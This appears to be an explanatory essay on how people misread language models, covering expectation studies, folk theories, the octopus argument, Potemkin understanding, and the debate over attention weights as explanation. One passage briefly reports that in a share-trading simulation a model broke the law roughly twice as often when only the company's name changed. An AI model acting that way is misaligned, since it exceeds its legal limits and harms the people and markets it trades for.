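After seeing a model answer one question, people form expectations about how it will answer others. To measure this, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, moral philosophy and arithmetic.

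For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model could predict fairly well which pairs would lead people to change it. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

These habits work reasonably well for judging people but can fail with a model. Participants who saw Llama 2 70B correctly work out a football player's position after a series of swaps became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. Two problems that look alike to a person may differ in how close the model is to choosing a wrong token, and users can't tell this from one correct answer.

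A more capable model can therefore be less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. If users recognize the first model's limits, they give it only arithmetic, and all its answers are correct. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, only 67% of its answers are correct.

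The researchers then compared eight real models with the expectations people would form from one earlier answer. When trusting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 matched those expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as rejecting a right one, GPT-4 came last at 0.379.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The examples support this, but the ranking for serious mistakes is weak evidence. The best model scored only 0.392, and a difference of 0.013 could easily depend on which 500 question pairs the researchers drew. They also used the small language model's predictions in place of real people's beliefs. All eight models are now old, and people may have learned better habits since.

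### Two ways to misread a reply

People also draw broader conclusions about what a language model is. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls these folk theories. People start from something true about language models and treat it as a complete explanation.

Suppose a user mentions a bereavement early in a chat and later asks for help declining a party invitation. The chatbot writes a tactful note that takes the loss into account, and the user may conclude that it understands and cares as a friend would. The chatbot did use a relevant detail well, in a situation that probably never appeared in its training text. Lin calls this functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. But inferring beliefs, feelings or aims from a well-performed task confuses competence with agency.

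Self-attention can bring the bereavement into the note without any concern for the user, so the note is weak evidence of concern. But the mechanism alone doesn't rule out concern, because a description of a concerned person's nerve cells wouldn't mention it either.

If a chatbot gets a question right, then gets it wrong when the user changes one word, the user may decide that its answers are random or that it never understood anything.

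Random choice plays a part, but the effect of a wording can be quite repeatable, even when it is hard to predict. In the share-trading simulation, changing only the company's name roughly doubled how often one model broke the law. Lin distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from a particular reply drawn from them, and changing the name changed the probabilities.

People who claim that a model understands nothing often point out that it only predicts the next token. Lin accepts that current models work this way, but argues that this doesn't determine what a finished system can do. For example, GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This shows that "next-token predictor" is a poor guide to ability, but not that the system understands genetics, since looking up an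 answer can raise a score without understanding.

Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. This is good practical advice, though "reliably" is hard to define when a model succeeds with one wording and fails with another. Lin also says that models lack humanlike understanding because they have no body, no lasting learning from use and no stable internal state. Scholars disagree about whether understanding requires these things.

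### Whether text can teach meaning

The field "remains deeply divided" on whether language models understand, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense.

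In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument against the view that language models understand text. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects those forms to something outside language. A system trained only on form is not given that connection in its training data, so they conclude that it has no way to learn meaning.

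"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

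Researchers disagree mainly about whether patterns in text contain enough information about the world to make up for a model's missing connection to it. Some researchers whom Mitchell and Krakauer cite argue that much of a word's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, which text reveals. For the other side, Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, a word that a model can use without ever having felt the sensation.

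Experiments don't clearly support either side. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people who learned an invented verb in active sentences readily extended it to passive ones, even without evidence of its meaning. Language models generalized according to similarity of meaning, which is surprising if they know only form. But *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that shared tokens are a better predictor of how models generalize than human ideas of meaning are. The studies used different tasks, and a model may rely on meaning in one task and surface wording in another.

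The mathematics of 2026 is a harder test for the octopus argument. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

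Bender and Koller's argument can partly accommodate this. Definitions and rules capture much of what mathematicians mean by "prime number", but a definition of "bear" doesn't put anyone in contact with a bear. Lean also checks proofs by manipulating symbols, and hardly anyone would say it understands them. But the octopus fails because its earlier messages didn't prepare it for a new problem, and the proof shows that a language model can help solve a problem nobody had solved before. Many current models also learn from images and from rewards for correct answers, so an argument about systems trained only on text doesn't fully apply to them.

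Prompt sensitivity doesn't settle whether language models understand meaning. A system that knew only the form of language might well change its answer when the wording changed, but models keep the same answer through most rewordings. A theory of what they understand has to explain why their answers sometimes change with the wording and why they usually don't.

### Shortcuts and false fronts

Mitchell and Krakauer describe unpredictable errors and poor generalization as key signs that AI systems lack understanding. One of their examples is BERT, which came close to human performance on a test of everyday arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" often predicted the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. It had learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives correct answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

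Shortcuts may also explain some of the errors described in earlier sections. One shortcut is to use every number in a problem, which works on most school exercises but fails when a number is irrelevant.

But this kind of shortcut can't account for the Riemann proof. The statement of the hypothesis contains no clue like "not", and Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step. Mitchell and Krakauer expected human intelligence to keep its advantage where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms are strong. That now looks doubtful, if unsolved mathematics counts as such a case. Their suggestion that machines might have new, nonhuman modes of understanding has held up better.

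Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when passing a test is evidence of understanding. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one. A keystone is a small set of questions $S$ that a person could answer correctly only by having the right interpretation. A model has "Potemkin understanding" if

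$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for every}\ x\in S,\quad\text{but}\quad f\neq f^*$$

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. A few questions are enough to expose the mistake because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. But a model might define a haiku correctly and still get the syllables wrong when it writes one, in which case the correct definition is little evidence that it understands the concept.

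The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even when they defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met the requirements, and 40% of the time to edit one correctly. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

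The paper also gives a failure rate of 55% for deciding whether an example fits a concept. The researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%. The models got about 28% of these questions wrong.

Giving a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. A student can memorize what a dominant strategy is and fail to find one in a table of payoffs. Rhyme may also be unusually hard for models because they receive tokens instead of sounds. Some of these failures may therefore be more human than the theory suggests, and others may come more from how the model receives text than from a poor grasp of the concept.

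To write a Lean proof, a model must apply definitions, not just recite them, because the checker rejects any misuse. The gap Mancoridis and colleagues found can therefore narrow greatly, at least in a field where a computer can point out each mistake. Their more general warning still holds. We could safely assume that a person who can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also find the notice period in a lease, but we couldn't assume the same of a model.

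### Judging by performance

Some scholars define understanding by what a system can do. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework based on the answers and explanations a system gives to a chosen set of questions. The framework can apply to both people and machines, and it treats understanding as a matter of degree, so a model might understand number theory well and medical triage poorly.

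On this view, the mathematics that language models produced in 2026 is evidence of considerable understanding. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so that proof doesn't show what Claude could do alone. Human guidance played a smaller part in the results OpenAI released in October. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

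Prompt sensitivity makes it harder to decide which performance counts as evidence of understanding. If a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten wordings, people who judge understanding by performance can say that it partly understands the question, or that it understands only when asked in certain ways. Either description fits the results, but a user can't tell from either one whether to trust the answer to an eleventh wording.

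In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think this practical problem makes the question of understanding unavoidable. They imagine a doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model. She can't tell from the model's 95% score on a medical test whether this diagnosis comes from a grasp of the disease or a superficial resemblance to other cases. She could ask instead whether the model's pattern-matching follows the causes of the disease, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that she would still be asking whether the model understands.

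Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people usually look for the wrong form of understanding in language models. We treat a person's understanding as a single thing behind many abilities, so failure at one counts against the others. A language model instead has many mechanisms that work in parallel and can support, duplicate or drown out one another. They compare it to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes on a table for the next group. Some jurors may reason well and others badly, whether or not the verdict is right.

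Several experiments described earlier are consistent with this. Qu and Gomes found attention heads that had opposite effects on the model's response to a distractor, and Codex could solve nearly all the altered school problems given enough attempts. A model may therefore have a sound method and still answer wrongly because another process prevailed, or it may reach the right answer by a shortcut.

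Queloz and Beckmann accept that the human brain also does many things at once, but argue that people's abilities go together reliably enough for us to treat each person as a single mind. Their standard is whether sound mechanisms reliably control the output. This explains how one system could produce both new theorems and sign errors, but users can't apply the standard because it requires looking inside a model. Even researchers have traced only a few of the mechanisms in large models.

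None of this research shows that the systems that produced the new mathematics have the same weaknesses as the models in the earlier sections, most of which were smaller or older. But a system's success at proving a theorem doesn't show whether it can handle an irrelevant paragraph in its prompt.

### What the word "attention" suggests

In everyday English, paying attention means noticing something and often caring about it. People judge whether a friend was paying attention by whether the friend remembers small details. Users can easily carry this meaning over to a chatbot, whose main operation is also called attention.

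An attention weight is only one token's share in a weighted average. Even the original transformer's decoder had 48 self-attention heads, eight in each of six layers, so there is no single answer to what it was paying attention to when it produced a word. A standard head also has to put its weight somewhere, even if only on an attention sink, while a person can decide that nothing in a room deserves attention.

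In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue that other words borrowed from the human mind, such as "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting", don't help people understand the factual errors they name. "Attention" differs slightly because it has an exact mathematical definition. This protects researchers from some of the confusion, but most users have never seen the definition.

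The word "attention" can also suggest the wrong remedy. Someone whose chatbot has ignored an instruction may write "Pay attention! I asked for British spelling." The reply may then improve because the message repeats the instruction near the end of the context, but the scolding doesn't change any setting in the model.

### Whether attention weights explain an answer

Researchers often display attention weights by shading the words of a text, with darker shades for larger weights. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the idea that this shading explains the model's answer. They studied recurrent networks that used attention to classify texts and answer questions.

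"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the output, and usually found weak agreement. It also searched for very different weights that would leave the model's output almost the same, and often found them.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a model rates a film review by adding up each word's value times its attention weight. "Dull" and "tedious" both have a value of −2, and "plot" has a value of 0. Weights of 0.8 on "dull", 0.1 on "tedious" and 0.1 on "plot" give a rating of −1.8. Swapping the weights on "dull" and "tedious" gives the same rating. A user who sees the first set of weights might conclude that "dull" decided the rating, while one who sees the second might conclude that "tedious" did.

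Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. They found it harder to train a whole model to give similar answers with different weights than to change the weights text by text. On some of the tests, giving every word the same weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those tests couldn't show much about attention. The original weights were also more useful than the alternatives for guiding a simpler network.

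The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different weights can sometimes lead to the same answer, but they argue that an explanation can be informative without being the only possible one. In the film example, both pictures correctly show that a negative word mattered more than "plot", though neither supports the claim that the rating depended on one particular word.

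*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues, identified another problem. A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. Another with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes a vector of length 0.3, more than three times as long. The team found that BERT gave large weights to markers that separate pieces of text, but these markers contributed little.

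Attention weights are even harder to interpret in large language models, because by the later layers a token's vector already contains information from other tokens. A large weight on "bank" may pass on information that originally came from "river". In Li and colleagues' study of long conversations, the attention an earlier reply received didn't show whether removing that reply would help.

Attention weights can therefore suggest where to look for the cause of an answer, but a shaded picture of them can't establish that cause on its own. Testing the suggestion requires changing something inside the model, as Qu and Gomes did.

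### Whether knowing the mechanism helps

People can sometimes predict a model's behaviour well without knowing how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants knew nothing about the algorithm except how it had ordered those posts, and had to guess which of two new posts it would rank higher.

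People predicted an algorithm's rankings best when it followed a concept that they already knew, that formed a single idea, and that the algorithm applied as they would. When any of these was missing, they did little better than chance. The algorithm's complexity mattered much less. Some rankings by large language models were easy to predict, while some based on simple word counts were not.

This experiment suggests why a lesson on self-attention might help users less than hoped, though it didn't test teaching. People can't work out from the softmax formula that "exactly eight words" will work better than "avoid any number other than eight". Most people also have no familiar concept for distinguishing wordings a model handles well from those it doesn't.

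A clearer picture of a system can also increase users' trust, even if the picture is no more accurate. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people draw where their data went when they booked a hotel through Gemini or ChatGPT. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used another company's. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of the ChatGPT setup, and trusted it more. The study was small, and it concerned privacy, so trust in a chatbot's answers may work differently.

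General warnings that a model can make mistakes don't always help. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which beginning programmers assumed that a model's code was correct even after being told it might contain bugs. They also cite research in which people who judged an AI system's strengths and weaknesses more accurately made better decisions with it. Knowing where a particular system fails may therefore be more useful than knowing only that it can fail. However, people who are good at a task may also be better at judging the system.

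No study described here taught people how self-attention works and then measured whether they got better at predicting a model's answers or judging when to trust them. A good test would randomly assign people to a lesson on self-attention, a set of examples in which small changes altered the answer, or neither. All participants would then predict which new changes would alter an answer and decide which answers to check.

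Better evidence supports changing how people work with a model. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with ordinary resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the latter group. As in the Oxford-led trial with members of the public, people using the model didn't automatically do as well as the model alone.

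In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then synthesized the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the new procedure, though differences between the participants in the two trials may also have contributed. The procedure let doctors compare the model's assessment with their own, and it didn't require them to know anything about attention.
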